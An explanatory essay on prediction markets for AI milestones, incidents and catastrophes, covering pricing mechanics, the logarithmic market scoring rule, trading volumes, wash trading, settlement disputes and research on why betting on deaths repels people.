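# Can Forecasting Markets on AI Catastrophes Survive Moral Repugnance and Manipulation?

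## How does a forecasting market turn bets into a probability?

In a forecasting market, also called a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Their bets set the price, which observers read as the event's probability. Could such a market work, and would lawmakers and the public let it last, when the event is an advance in artificial intelligence (AI), an accident with an AI system, a crime committed with one, or a catastrophe?

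Forecasting markets earned their reputation in politics. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) cites a count in which the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange for bets on US presidential elections, beat major opinion polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. The business has since grown. Kalshi opened in 2021 as the first federally licensed exchange of this type in the United States. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) counts about 588 million trades, worth $24.6 billion, on Kalshi's rival Polymarket between November 2022 and March 2026.

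### One contract, two sides

People on these exchanges trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. For example, a contract might pay $1 if, before the end of 2027, attackers use AI to cut power to at least a million people and a named government agency confirms it. If one trader buys the YES side for 2 cents, another puts in 98 cents for NO, and the exchange holds the dollar until the agency reports. The YES holder gains 98 cents from the NO holder if the blackout happens and loses 2 cents to the NO holder if it does not.

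A trader who thinks the true chance is 5% expects each YES contract to pay 5 cents on average, so at a price of 2 cents she expects to make 3 cents on each. Her buying uses up the cheapest offers, and the price rises until she no longer sees a bargain, runs out of money, or is unwilling to risk more. A trader who thinks the chance is 1% buys NO instead, paying 98 cents for a contract she values at 99, and pushes the price of YES down. This mechanism lets Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, treat the price as an approximate consensus forecast. Buying NO is less attractive here, though, because it ties up 98 cents for an expected gain of 1 cent, while buying YES risks 2 cents for an expected gain of 3.

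### When 2 cents does not mean 2%

Fees make the price a slightly less precise measure of probability. Kalshi told its regulator in 2022 that it charged 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P) dollars on a trade, rounded up to the next cent, where C is the number of contracts and P the price in dollars. A hundred contracts at 2 cents cost $2.00 plus a 14-cent fee. Anyone who puts the chance between about 1.86% and 2.14% has no reason to trade, so the price can stay at 2 cents while opinion shifts within that range. On a single 1-cent contract, rounding alone doubled the cost. Until 20 November 2026, Polymarket used a formula of the same form, with a rate of 0.04 for technology questions and no fee for geopolitical ones.

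The distribution of money among traders matters more than fees, because a market weights beliefs by the money behind them. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, showed that the price exactly equals the traders' average belief if they have logarithmic utility (a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to rich and poor) and the rich hold the same views as everyone else. If only the first condition holds, the price is an average weighted by wealth. For example, if a trader with $90,000 believes the chance is 1% and a trader with $10,000 believes it is 11%, the market clears at 2 cents, although the plain average of their beliefs is 6%. Weighting by wealth may improve the forecast if people get rich in these markets by having been right before, but this is less clear if their money came from somewhere else.

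Traders' attitudes to risk also affect the price. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, traders more cautious than those with logarithmic utility push prices towards $0 or $1, and less cautious traders pull them towards 50 cents. With moderate disagreement, the price is usually within one percentage point of the mean belief, but the gap is widest near $0 and $1, and one point is half of a 2-cent price. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) recall a model that allows a wider gap, in which traders are indifferent to risk and stake everything they have. In that model, a price of p is compatible with any mean belief from p² to 2p − p², so a price of 2 cents could reflect a mean belief anywhere between 0.04% and 3.96%.

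Trading records also show mispricing at low prices. Bürgi and colleagues collected more than 300,000 Kalshi contract prices from 2021 to April 2025. Events with higher-priced contracts happened more often, and prices became more accurate as the closing date approached. But people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias, and a small pricing error is enough to produce it. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% on average before fees.

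On Polymarket, even the direction of the bias depends on how one averages the returns. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar when they pooled all the money, though the margin of error included zero. The loss was 6.3 cents when they weighted each contract equally, and it became a gain of 4.1 cents when they first grouped related contracts by event. Accuracy also varied with timing in Kalshi's sports markets, where *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found prices close to the true frequencies in the middle of a contract's life and far from them near the end.

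*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analyzes 41.6 million Kalshi trades and finds that traders systematically overbet YES in markets that mostly settle NO. This is probably the most telling result for disasters, since a contract on an AI catastrophe would belong to that class. A price of 2 cents on such a contract is decent evidence that traders think the event is unlikely, but poor evidence that its probability is 2% rather than 1% or 0.5%.

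### Who takes the other side?

Every bet needs a counterparty, which Kalshi and Polymarket find through an order book, a public list of standing offers. A "maker" posts an offer to buy YES or NO at a chosen price, and a "taker" accepts it. Bürgi and colleagues show the order book for a contract on US inflation on 7 May 2025. YES was on offer at 32 cents and NO at 72 cents. Buying NO at 72 cents is the same as selling YES at 28 cents, so the implied probability was between 28% and 32%. The website displayed the price of the last trade, 28 cents. Only $33.60 worth of YES was available at 32 cents, and the next $3,336 worth cost 33 cents per contract. This depth, or how much one can trade before the price moves appreciably, is called liquidity.

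A question about inflation attracts many traders, but an obscure question about AI may attract only three, no two of them online at the same time. The order book is then empty, so there is no price to read. Chen and Pennock raise a more awkward problem, which is that one trader's gain in an order book is another's loss. A rational trader should therefore wonder what the person on the other side knows, and by that logic nobody should trade at all.

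A sponsor who wants the forecast can get round both difficulties by funding an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. Because the sponsor covers any losses, the traders as a group can come out ahead, which gives informed people a reason to take part. Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026) note in *LOPMM* that federal regulation bars US exchanges from taking a side of any trade, so presumably an outside party would have to fund the formula.

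### The logarithmic rule

Most such markets adopted a formula from Hanson. He started with the scoring rule, a way of paying a single expert so that she earns the most on average by reporting her honest probability. He then let anyone replace the current report with a new one if they agreed to pay the previous reporter's score. The intermediate payments cancel, so the sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last probabilities, however many people trade.

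In practice the market maker sells contracts. Let q1 be the number of YES contracts outstanding, q2 the number of NO contracts, and b a sum in dollars that the sponsor chooses. The cost function is

C = b ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

and a trader pays whatever amount her purchase adds to C. The price of one more YES contract is the slope of that function:

p = e^(q1/b) / (e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

The prices of YES and NO always add up to $1. Buying YES leaves q2 alone, and a little algebra turns the cost function into C = q2 − b ln(1 − p). Pushing the price of YES from p up to p′ therefore costs

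b ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′))

If the event happens, the trader who did the pushing ends up b ln(p′/p) ahead. If it does not, she loses what she paid.

The blackout contract, for example, has b = $10,000 and a starting price of 2%. The sponsor sets that price by crediting the NO side with 38,918 imaginary contracts. Later chapters use these numbers again.

| YES price pushed from 2% to | Contracts bought | Cost, lost if there is no blackout | Profit if there is a blackout |
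|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,474 | $311 | $9,163 |
| 10% | 16,946 | $852 | $16,094 |
| 50% | 38,918 | $6,729 | $32,189 |
| 90% | 60,890 | $22,824 | $38,067 |

A trader who believes the chance is 10% maximizes her expected profit, at $843, by moving the price to 10%. She would expect $636 if she stopped at 5% and $476 if she went on to 20%. The rule therefore rewards her for moving the price to her own belief, at least if she is indifferent to risk and trades only once. Chen and Pennock note that a trader who can trade repeatedly may do better by bluffing first and then correcting the traders she misled.

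The sponsor's loss is capped. Moshrefi and colleagues show that it equals b times the logarithm of the ratio of the winning side's final price to its starting price. If the blackout happens, the loss can't exceed b ln(1/p0), where p0 is the starting price of YES. Here that cap is $39,120. If no blackout happens, the most the sponsor can lose is $202. If the starting price of 2% was the right probability, the expected loss is at most about $980, even when the traders end up knowing the answer for certain. The cap is higher for rarer events. It would be $6,931 at a starting price of 50% and $69,078 at 0.1%.

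The choice of b sets both the sponsor's greatest possible loss and the market's liquidity. Doubling b doubles that loss and also doubles what it costs to move the price any given distance. If b is too small, a handful of contracts moves the price sharply, and if it is too large, even heavy trading hardly moves it. Chen and Pennock call the choice "more art than science".

### Markets without money, and forecasts without markets

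In a real-money market, traders stake cash and can withdraw their winnings. In a play-money market, traders use a currency they cannot cash out and compete for standing or prizes. The Hollywood Stock Exchange, where players speculate on films and film stars, has long worked this way, with automated market makers. In a forecasting tournament, people state probabilities instead of trading, and the organisers score them on accuracy once the outcomes are known.

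The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a certain model will be released by June and a 2% chance that the blackout will happen. The model is released and the blackout does not happen. Her scores are (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004, for an average of 0.0452.

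The second of those numbers shows a weakness in the Brier score. If she had said 0.2% for the blackout instead of 2%, she would have scored 0.000004, a difference too small to matter in an average that includes any ordinary miss. Even if the blackout had happened, the two forecasts would have scored 0.960 and 0.996. A tenfold difference in risk matters a great deal to a planner deciding how much to spend on protecting the grid, but it barely changes the Brier score, so it would take a very large number of such questions to tell the better forecaster from the worse.

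### Four kinds of AI question

Capability milestones are stated levels of AI performance, or model releases, reached by a stated date. They occur often, involve no deaths, and usually leave a public record, such as a test result or an announcement. Many are uncertain enough to trade in the middle of the price range, where prices are easiest to trust. Their weakness is that the developer's staff may know the outcome before other traders do.

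An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Minor incidents happen often enough to test forecasters. But someone has to decide whether the AI was the cause, and the company involved may be the only one with the evidence. Once there are victims, betting also looks repugnant to people outside the market.

In a misuse event, such as the blackout, a person uses AI to cause harm on purpose. The attacker could buy YES before acting, a worry that hardly arises for an accident. Contracts on serious cases will probably also trade at a few cents, where fees, wealth and overbetting distort the price most.

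This mechanism fails for extinction-level catastrophes. If one happens, nobody will be left to confirm it or collect winnings, so a trader who thinks the market's 2% is far too low has no reason to correct it. Chen and Pennock use human extinction as their example of an outcome that nobody can measure. For such cases they turn to peer prediction, which pays each forecaster according to what the other forecasters say.

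## What do people already bet on about AI, and how much money is involved?

The largest markets on AI are about one kind of capability milestone, having the top-ranked model at the end of the month. Polymarket words the question as "Which company has the best AI model end of November?" and Kalshi as "What will be the top AI model on Nov. 30, 2026?" Both settle on the text leaderboard of Arena, a website that ranks models by having users compare their answers. On 24 November, Polymarket's odds were 97.25% for Google and 1.45% for Anthropic, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). Trading on the November race had by then reached about $1.95 million across the two sites.

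DeFi Rate's figures for Polymarket add up to about $202 million from August 2025 to October 2026, with a peak of $36.3 million in December 2025 and only $4.2 million in October 2026. Kalshi's add up to about $11.8 million. These amounts are a tiny part of the exchanges' business. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi handled roughly $142 billion of trading in the third quarter of 2026. Kalshi's three monthly top-model markets in that quarter came to $2.1 million, or about $1 of every $68,000 traded.

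People also bet on more distant milestones. Around January 2026, Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet whose listings appear to come from Kalshi, showed $507,000 of trading on "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Prices implied a 23% chance that OpenAI would achieve it before 2028 and a 40% chance before 2030. A market on which AI would be best at the end of 2026 had drawn about the same amount, with Google's Gemini at 51%.

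### Betting on a survey

Crypto.com, a cryptocurrency company, planned a different type of AI market for September 2026. In *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market*, Webster (2026) announced it on behalf of PYMNTS, a payments news and research company. Traders would bet on whether AI use had crossed a stated threshold, for example among consumers seeking health advice or companies replacing software. The contracts would trade on an exchange affiliated with Crypto.com and supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. Webster promised more than 20 contracts at launch, while PYMNTS's product page, *The AI Prediction Market*, advertises more than 50.

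Every contract settles on PYMNTS's own data, which it says come from a monthly survey of 4,000 US adults, a quarterly survey of 500 US companies, and a quarterly analysis of public companies' filings and earnings reports. Webster argues that no trader can change what 4,000 Americans did last month, but sampling luck could still decide who gets paid if the threshold lies close to the true figure. A random sample of 4,000 has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, and a sample of 500 has one of about 4.4 points. Traders also have to trust PYMNTS, which both collects the data and is a partner in the market. These contracts track how widely people use AI, so they would reveal little about accidents or catastrophes.

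### Questions about harm

Traders have bet real money on an AI model's availability, which is close to betting on an incident. In June 2026 Struct, a site that tracks event-contract trades, listed "Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 15?" with NO at 93% and $45,100 traded. Questions about deaths or damage are easiest to find on Manifold, which uses a play-money currency called mana, and on Metaculus, where people state probabilities without staking anything.

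Two of Manifold's questions are about incidents: *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* and *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* Two more are about catastrophes: *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* at least a million deaths, and *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) includes a question on whether an AI failure will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs.

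| Question | Forecast | Participants | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths from one AI incident | 25% by end of 2026, 71% by end of 2030 | 71 | October 2025 |
| Manifold: AI blamed for at least 1,000 deaths by end of 2035 | 73% | 6 | February 2026 |
| Manifold: rogue AI causes at least 1 million deaths | 3% before 2030, 22% never | 8 | February 2026 |
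| Manifold: AI kills over 5% of humans within three months, before 2030 | 5% | 7 | March 2025 |
| Metaculus: AI is the cause, if a global catastrophe occurs | 30% | 384 | October 2024 |

Even fewer markets cover misuse. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* covered both misuse and malfunctions, but its creator required a direct and unambiguous link to the AI. One commenter predicted that no event would ever meet that standard. Most other markets that mention misuse exclude it. For example, Manifold's *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident*, which concerns an accident with 500 deaths by 2028, excludes terrorist attacks and weapons.

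The money seems to be concentrated in bets on leaderboards, while questions about harm attract little trading. The 73% forecast came from six people using play money, so it is closer to a small group's opinion than to a market price. Polymarket or Kalshi may also list contracts on AI deaths, so the evidence that questions about harm are thinly traded is stronger than the evidence that they are traded only in play money.

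Metaculus is an exception to the pattern. Besides the 384 people in the table, it counted 329 forecasters on whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by at least 95%. By comparison, a question on smuggling AI chips into China had 38, and one on who will develop the first transformative AI had 104. The catastrophe series has been collecting forecasts since 2018, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, hundreds of people were willing to forecast AI catastrophe when they didn't have to stake money. A later chapter discusses why so few of them would lock up money on it.

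### A curve over death tolls

*The curve of AI death*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to create a set of markets on Manifold for different death tolls. Together, the markets would show how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises, whereas a single yes-or-no question on extinction doesn't cover smaller disasters. The idea is modeled on the bond market's yield curve, which shows interest rates for loans of different lengths.

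According to the post, plagues, wars and financial disasters roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size cuts the probability by the same factor. If traders gave 40% to at least 100 deaths and 20% to at least 1,000, they should give 10% to at least 10,000. Some people who worry about AI expect something close to all or nothing, in which AI kills a few people in car crashes and then everyone at once. That belief would make the curve flat between a few hundred deaths and several billion. The post argues that the case for this is too weak to justify moving so far from the usual pattern.

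Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* is a similar attempt in a single market. Traders bet on the most harm an AI system will cause within three days by 2027. They put 64% on the lowest bracket, which ends at 100 deaths or $100 million, and 5% on the highest, which starts at 100,000 deaths or $100 billion. The average was 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, and the top bracket accounted for at least 136,000 of those deaths or $136 billion of that damage. The market had three traders, and a small mana trade by one of them could have halved the average.

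A usable curve also needs a single definition of an AI disaster, so nobody can build one by combining questions that different people wrote. The table has a 3% chance that a rogue AI kills a million people before 2030, and a 5% chance that AI kills over 5% of humanity, which is more than 400 million people, before the same date. With one definition, the larger disaster couldn't be more likely than the smaller one. But the two prices come from different years and different small groups of traders, and the rogue-AI question excludes deaths that result from human decisions, with AI serving merely as a tool.

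### Why $202 million is not $202 million

Polymarket's volume figures overstate how much money is traded, even in the leaderboard markets, because they count each contract as $1. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, found that the 29.0 billion contracts traded on Polymarket up to October 2025 had cost $15.5 billion. DeFi Rate's Kalshi totals also count each contract as $1.

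The gap is much wider for long shots. Polymarket's January 2026 market on the best AI model had a reported volume of $29.0 million. Accrue, which republishes such figures, attributes $7.5 million of that to bets on Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, while Struct puts the Meituan volume at $258,000, from 551 traders. The most likely explanation is that Accrue shows the number of contracts and Struct shows dollars. In a run of trades on Struct's page, buyers typically paid $1 for 1,000 contracts, and a single account took the other side of nearly all the trades.

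Even an accurate dollar total measures past trading, while liquidity depends on the offers currently in the order book. The same contracts can change hands many times, and each sale adds to the volume without adding an offer to the book. In April 2026, Accrue showed $3.9 million in volume but only $34,000 in liquidity for the contract on whether OpenAI would have the best model that month.

The best data on this come from *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026), which studied the order books of 600 Polymarket markets between February and April 2026. Most of these markets were about cryptocurrency or sports, so AI markets may differ. Dubach's estimates imply that, among markets of similar price, duration and category, one with ten times the trading volume would have only about 2.6 times the depth (orders waiting to be filled). A median of 14% of the contracts on offer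 at the ten best prices were available at the best price, so anyone placing a large order soon had to accept worse prices.

The spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, also grew relative to the price as contracts got cheaper. It was typically 4% of the price for contracts near 50 cents and 18% for those below 10 cents. On the 2-cent blackout contract from the first chapter, an 18% spread would mean buying at about 2.2 cents and selling at about 1.8, so a trader who bought and immediately sold would lose nearly a fifth of her stake. Cheap contracts had these wider spreads even though their order books were, if anything, deeper.

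### Trading with oneself

Some of the volume involves no real bet. In a wash trade, one person or a colluding group takes both sides, so volume rises while nobody's overall position changes. US law forbids this. When Sirolly and colleagues wrote, wash trading was cheap on Polymarket because the exchange charged no fees and did not verify identities. It was also potentially profitable, since traders expected Polymarket to give its active users a new cryptocurrency.

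Sirolly and colleagues looked for accounts that close nearly every position they open and trade mostly with other accounts that do the same. They first scored each account on how consistently it closed its positions. Because an honest short-term trader can also score highly on this measure, the researchers then replaced each score with a weighted average of the account's first score and the scores of everyone it had traded with. They repeated this until the scores stopped changing. This lowers the score of a day trader who deals with the general public, while members of a closed ring keep high scores because they trade with one another. The researchers classed trades between two high-scoring accounts as likely wash trades.

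By this measure, nearly a quarter of all volume up to October 2025 was probably fictitious. The weekly share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back to about 20% in early October. In a market on Germany's next government, one account sold 12,000 contracts and bought them back, repeating this 280 times within hours at prices around a tenth of a cent. These trades generated a volume of 6.7 million contracts, although 12,000 contracts cost at most about $24.

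These are estimates, since nobody can check who owns the accounts. The share ranged from 45% in sports to 3% in cryptocurrency, so applying any one figure to AI would be unwise. Dubach used a much narrower test, which catches only accounts that trade with themselves or reverse a trade within about four minutes, and found a median of 1% in early 2026 and a maximum of 22%. Those figures are a lower bound, so they can't show that wash trading has gone away. Yash Kanoria, one of Sirolly's co-authors, told Fortune (2025), "Wash trading doesn't add liquidity or information to the market".

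### Did the AI do it?

Leaderboard markets are popular partly because a public table settles them, but their rules can still surprise traders. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket while every model on Kalshi's list lost, because Kalshi's contracts name individual models and the winning model wasn't listed. For December, the two exchanges will check the table two hours apart. Polymarket uses alphabetical order to pick a winner if companies are still tied after its other tests.

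Bets about harm from AI are far harder to settle. Manifold's question on $1 billion in losses is one of the more careful attempts to define such harm. Its creator counts each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough, and requires a single event that would not have happened without an advanced AI system. The crash of an AI-piloted aircraft or the collapse of an AI-designed building would count, but an ordinary software bug or a stock-market dip that soon reverses would not.

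The question's creator decides the outcome, rather than a database or official report, and has promised not to bet. Readers soon found cases that the rules did not cover. One asked whether the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers around the world in 2024 would have counted if a chatbot had written the bug. The creator was reluctant to blame the AI if a human had reviewed the code. Another asked about people who use AI to cause a disaster. It counts if they tell the AI to do it and leave the planning to the AI, but not if they use it as a research assistant. A bomb built with ChatGPT's help counts only if ChatGPT invented a new and much more powerful type. Under these rules, whether the blackout in the first chapter counts depends on who did the planning, and perhaps only the attackers would know that.

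If a year has only borderline cases, the creator cancels that year's bets and returns the stakes. One trader complained that this would also take back profits from people who had already sold. Cancelling bets also changes the meaning of the price. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a clear AI disaster, a 10% chance of a borderline one and an 80% chance of neither. Since cancelled bets are refunded, the fair price is 10/(10 + 80), or about 11%, although the chance of some disaster involving AI is 20%.

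A market on AI disasters would settle the same way if an engineer stopped an AI system minutes before it shut down a power grid as it would after a year of perfect safety. This leaves out useful evidence, because near misses are presumably more common than disasters and would give forecasters more events to be scored on. But a market on near misses would need someone to report them, and a company that has just avoided a billion-dollar accident has little reason to do so.

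Manifold's question on 1,000 deaths relies more on outside authorities. It accepts an official report from a government, court, accident investigator or major international body, or a credible article about such a finding from a major news organisation. The source must describe AI as a primary cause of the deaths, and the creator or Manifold's moderators judge borderline cases. The original rules asked for one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents. In December 2025 the creator added that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars would count once they reached 1,000 over the years, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. This made NO less likely to win, to the disadvantage of anyone who had bought it under the original rules.

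## Why does betting on disaster repel people, and is the objection sound?

The creator of Manifold's question on AI losses counted each death as $10 million in order to settle it. Many people find any such figure offensive. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) explains the offence as a reaction to a taboo trade-off, an exchange of something people hold sacred, such as human life, for something ordinary, such as money.

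Their theory distinguishes four ways people organise their dealings. In communal sharing, members of a group share a benefit without keeping count, as they do with clean air or police protection. Authority ranking puts people in order of precedence. Equality matching keeps things even, for example by giving each person one vote. Market pricing compares things by ratios, such as prices. People take offence when somebody applies one system to a matter they think belongs to another, and they usually react worst when somebody applies market pricing to communal sharing. Most Americans assume they owe one another some protection from harm, which is a communal duty. A contract that pays $1 if a thousand people die applies market pricing to that duty.

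A bet on a disaster is an unusual case, though, because nobody gives up a life for money, and a trader who buys the blackout contract from the first chapter spends only 2 cents. Fiske and Tetlock define taboo trade-offs broadly enough to include her bet, but the main experiments used stories in which somebody weighs a life or a right against money, so they apply to betting only by analogy.

### Outrage in the laboratory

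In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked 127 students from campus political groups to judge routine purchases, such as food, a house or a lawyer's services, and trades that US law forbids or restricts, such as buying organs, votes or the right to adopt an orphan. Their outrage index combined anger, harsh judgements of anyone who would allow the trade, and the wish to punish or avoid such people. On a seven-point scale, it averaged 4.48 for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones. Libertarians hardly minded either kind, though there were only 12 of them.

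The students also had a chance at "moral cleansing", an act that reaffirms one's values after contact with something tainted. They rated how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Among students who had already read the list of taboo trades, liberals scored 5.68 and conservatives 5.46, compared with 4.35 and 4.48 among those who answered before reading it. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that thinking about the trades made people feel contaminated, but concede that the list may instead have made such a law seem more likely to pass.

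In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, who is five, or on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, he has one liver and must choose which of two dying boys receives it. Some participants read that Robert decided quickly and easily, while others read that he agonised for a long time.

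| Robert's choice | Outrage if he decides quickly | Outrage if he decides slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Money or a life: he saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Money or a life: he keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| One life or another: average of both choices | 4.37 | 3.18 |

When a manager had to choose between money and a child's life, saving the child after long thought drew more than twice as much outrage as saving the child quickly. When he had to choose between lives, long thought made people think better of him. A market on deaths probably resembles slow deliberation over a taboo trade-off between money and life, because its price stays on display for months and changes with every trade.

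Promoters of such markets could exploit this difference. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) claims that people often acquiesce once somebody redescribes a taboo trade-off as a routine or tragic one. Robert could say that better equipment would save other patients. A promoter could say that the real choice is between the lives an early warning might save and the distaste of watching people bet. The hospital experiment supports this tactic only indirectly, because it compared two different dilemmas rather than two descriptions of the same one. Fiske and Tetlock also say that officials who can't avoid a taboo trade-off obscure it, delay it or pass it to someone else. An exchange can't obscure its prices, because its only justification is that it publishes them.

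### Blame for a harmless bet

In *Benefiting From Misfortune When Harmless Actions Are Judged to Be Morally Blameworthy*, Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman (2012) tested a case much closer to an event contract. They had 97 people read about Mr Green, a fund manager who buys bonds. Some read that the bonds gained value only if an earthquake struck a certain poor country within two years, and one did. The rest read that the bonds gained value only if no earthquake struck, and none did. Blame for Mr Green averaged 4.33 on a nine-point scale when he profited from the earthquake and 2.35 when he profited from its absence.

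Mr Green could not have caused the earthquake by buying a bond, but readers might have blamed him because they were upset about the disaster. So Inbar and colleagues ran another study, with 200 people, about an investor who bet on a company's share price. Participants blamed him more for betting on a fall than for betting on a rise (3.68 against 2.55), and it made no difference whether the price then fell. The researchers suggest that people condemn the investor for giving himself a reason to want harm, which the paper calls a "wicked desire". The disapproval was fairly mild, however, and even the earthquake bet scored below the middle of the scale.

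People also avoid such gains themselves. *Explaining reluctance to benefit from others' misfortune* describes five studies, one of a television game show and four with betting tasks, in which people were reluctant to profit from other people's bad luck even though their choices had no effect on it. If these people refuse to buy YES on a disaster, or buy it only when it is very cheap, the price will stay below the true probability. Bartlett's finding that traders overbet YES suggests the price could instead be too high, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger for disasters.

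### Can good arguments overcome repugnance?

Third parties who disapprove of a trade can stop it even if buyer and seller both want it. Roth (2007) argues in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* that such disapproval limits markets as effectively as technology does. In 1998, for example, Californians voted 60 to 40 to ban the sale of horsemeat for people to eat, though it apparently remains legal in pet food. Attitudes can change in either direction. Lending at interest was once widely considered repugnant and is now ordinary, while selling oneself into indentured servitude went from common to illegal.

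Roth finds repugnance hard to predict. A US government plan for a market on terrorism collapsed amid outrage in 2003, while markets on other current events thrived. One pattern is that adding cash can make an acceptable act repugnant, as with donating a kidney. Roth identifies three worries about cash: that it turns people into objects, that it coerces the poor, and that it starts a slide towards something worse. For AI, the last worry would be that bets on leaderboards lead to bets on deaths. Economists usually answer that regulators can draw a line. They often argue as if explaining the benefits clearly enough would overcome repugnance, but Roth observes that many opponents of kidney sales remain unmoved.

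The survey evidence is more favorable to the economists. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2015), in *Sacred Values?*, surveyed 3,417 people in the United States and found that explaining how payments could ease the organ shortage raised support for such payments from 52% to 72%. The size of such shifts depended on the activity, so attitudes toward disaster bets might change quite differently. The survey also measured only stated opinions, and a public fight over a new law would expose people to opposing arguments too.

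Elias, Lacetera and Macis also asked how large the benefit had to be. In their *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions*, the median respondent would accept payments by a public agency if they raised the annual kidney supply by six percentage points, but would accept private payments only for a gain of thirty points. Concern about fairness explained the gap. These medians hide a lot of disagreement, since *Paying for Kidneys*, by the same economists, found strong polarization among 2,666 US residents.

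Disaster markets have no figure comparable to the number of kidney transplants, because nobody has shown how many lives their prices have saved. Public sponsorship doesn't seem to protect them much from repugnance either, since the terrorism market was a government project.

### What the public says

Two polls from 2026 asked Americans about specific kinds of bet. *Exclusive-Most Americans oppose betting on elections, government events, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (Prentice and Lange, 2026) reports a survey of 4,506 adults. The polling firm Public First conducted the other, Politico's *Poll* (2026). Blockport's *Americans Oppose Election Prediction Markets, Poll Finds* gives most of its figures.

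| Subject of the bet | Public First: should be illegal / legal | Reuters/Ipsos: oppose / support |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 64% / not reported | not asked |
| Wars (Public First) or US military actions (Reuters/Ipsos) | 57% / not reported | 65% / 8% |
| Elections | 44% / 30% | 60% / 13% |
| Weather | 24% / 46% | not asked |
| Sports | 23% / 53% | 43% / 29% |

Some people apparently oppose a bet without wanting to ban it, which may be why the Reuters/Ipsos figures for elections and sports are so much higher. Kalshi called that poll biased and complained of leading questions about "betting on war". Sataua (2026) points out in *Most Americans oppose election betting* that the questionnaire never used the word "war". But it didn't ask how familiar people were with these markets, and an Ipsos poll in March had found that only 21% were very or somewhat familiar with them.

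Polls that ask broader questions also show more opposition than support. FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets* cites a March 2026 poll in which likely voters opposed bets on government actions by 59% to 28%, but the question covered both military strikes and what politicians say in speeches. In Navigator Research's *Americans Oppose Unfair Prediction Markets Usage, Even if Few Are Following It*, 49% wanted Congress to ban bets on government actions such as war, and 28% did not.

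There seems to be no published poll on bets about AI. Bets on an AI-assisted attack would probably draw about as much opposition as bets on terrorism, and bets on a benchmark score about as little as bets on sports. Opposition to bets on AI accidents is harder to predict. Few people want to ban weather bets, even though storms kill, which might mean that people object much more to bets on deliberate harm than to bets on misfortune. But the word "weather" may have made them think of tomorrow's temperature rather than hurricanes.

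### Profiting from deaths

Polls show that people object to betting on disaster, but they don't settle whether the objection is sound. Suppose a trader pushes the blackout contract from 2% to 10%. If the blackout happens, she makes $16,094 while hospitals run short of power. Many people would say that nobody should profit from a blackout.

But plenty of people profit from misfortune without blame, including undertakers, surgeons and the makers of emergency generators. The trader's winnings come from a sponsor or from other traders, who all agreed to the terms, and they don't make the victims any poorer. However, a surgeon helps the injured, while the trader has helped only if her trade warned somebody in time. Whether this objection is sound therefore depends on whether prices save lives.

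Whether a trader hopes for disaster also depends on why she trades. In *Catastrophe markets*, Pietruska asks readers to imagine an uninsured homeowner who lost everything in the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires and bet against their containment to recover some of the loss. Similarly, a hospital that would lose $1 million in a blackout might buy 500,000 YES contracts for $10,000. It would still be about half a million dollars worse off if the power failed, so it would still hope to avoid a blackout. Someone who sees only the trades can't tell whether the buyer is hedging or speculating.

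A bet on a benchmark score involves no deaths, so most people don't object to it. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely to kill people may still object. To her, a contract on when OpenAI will achieve AGI is already a bet on something dangerous.

### Hoping for the disaster

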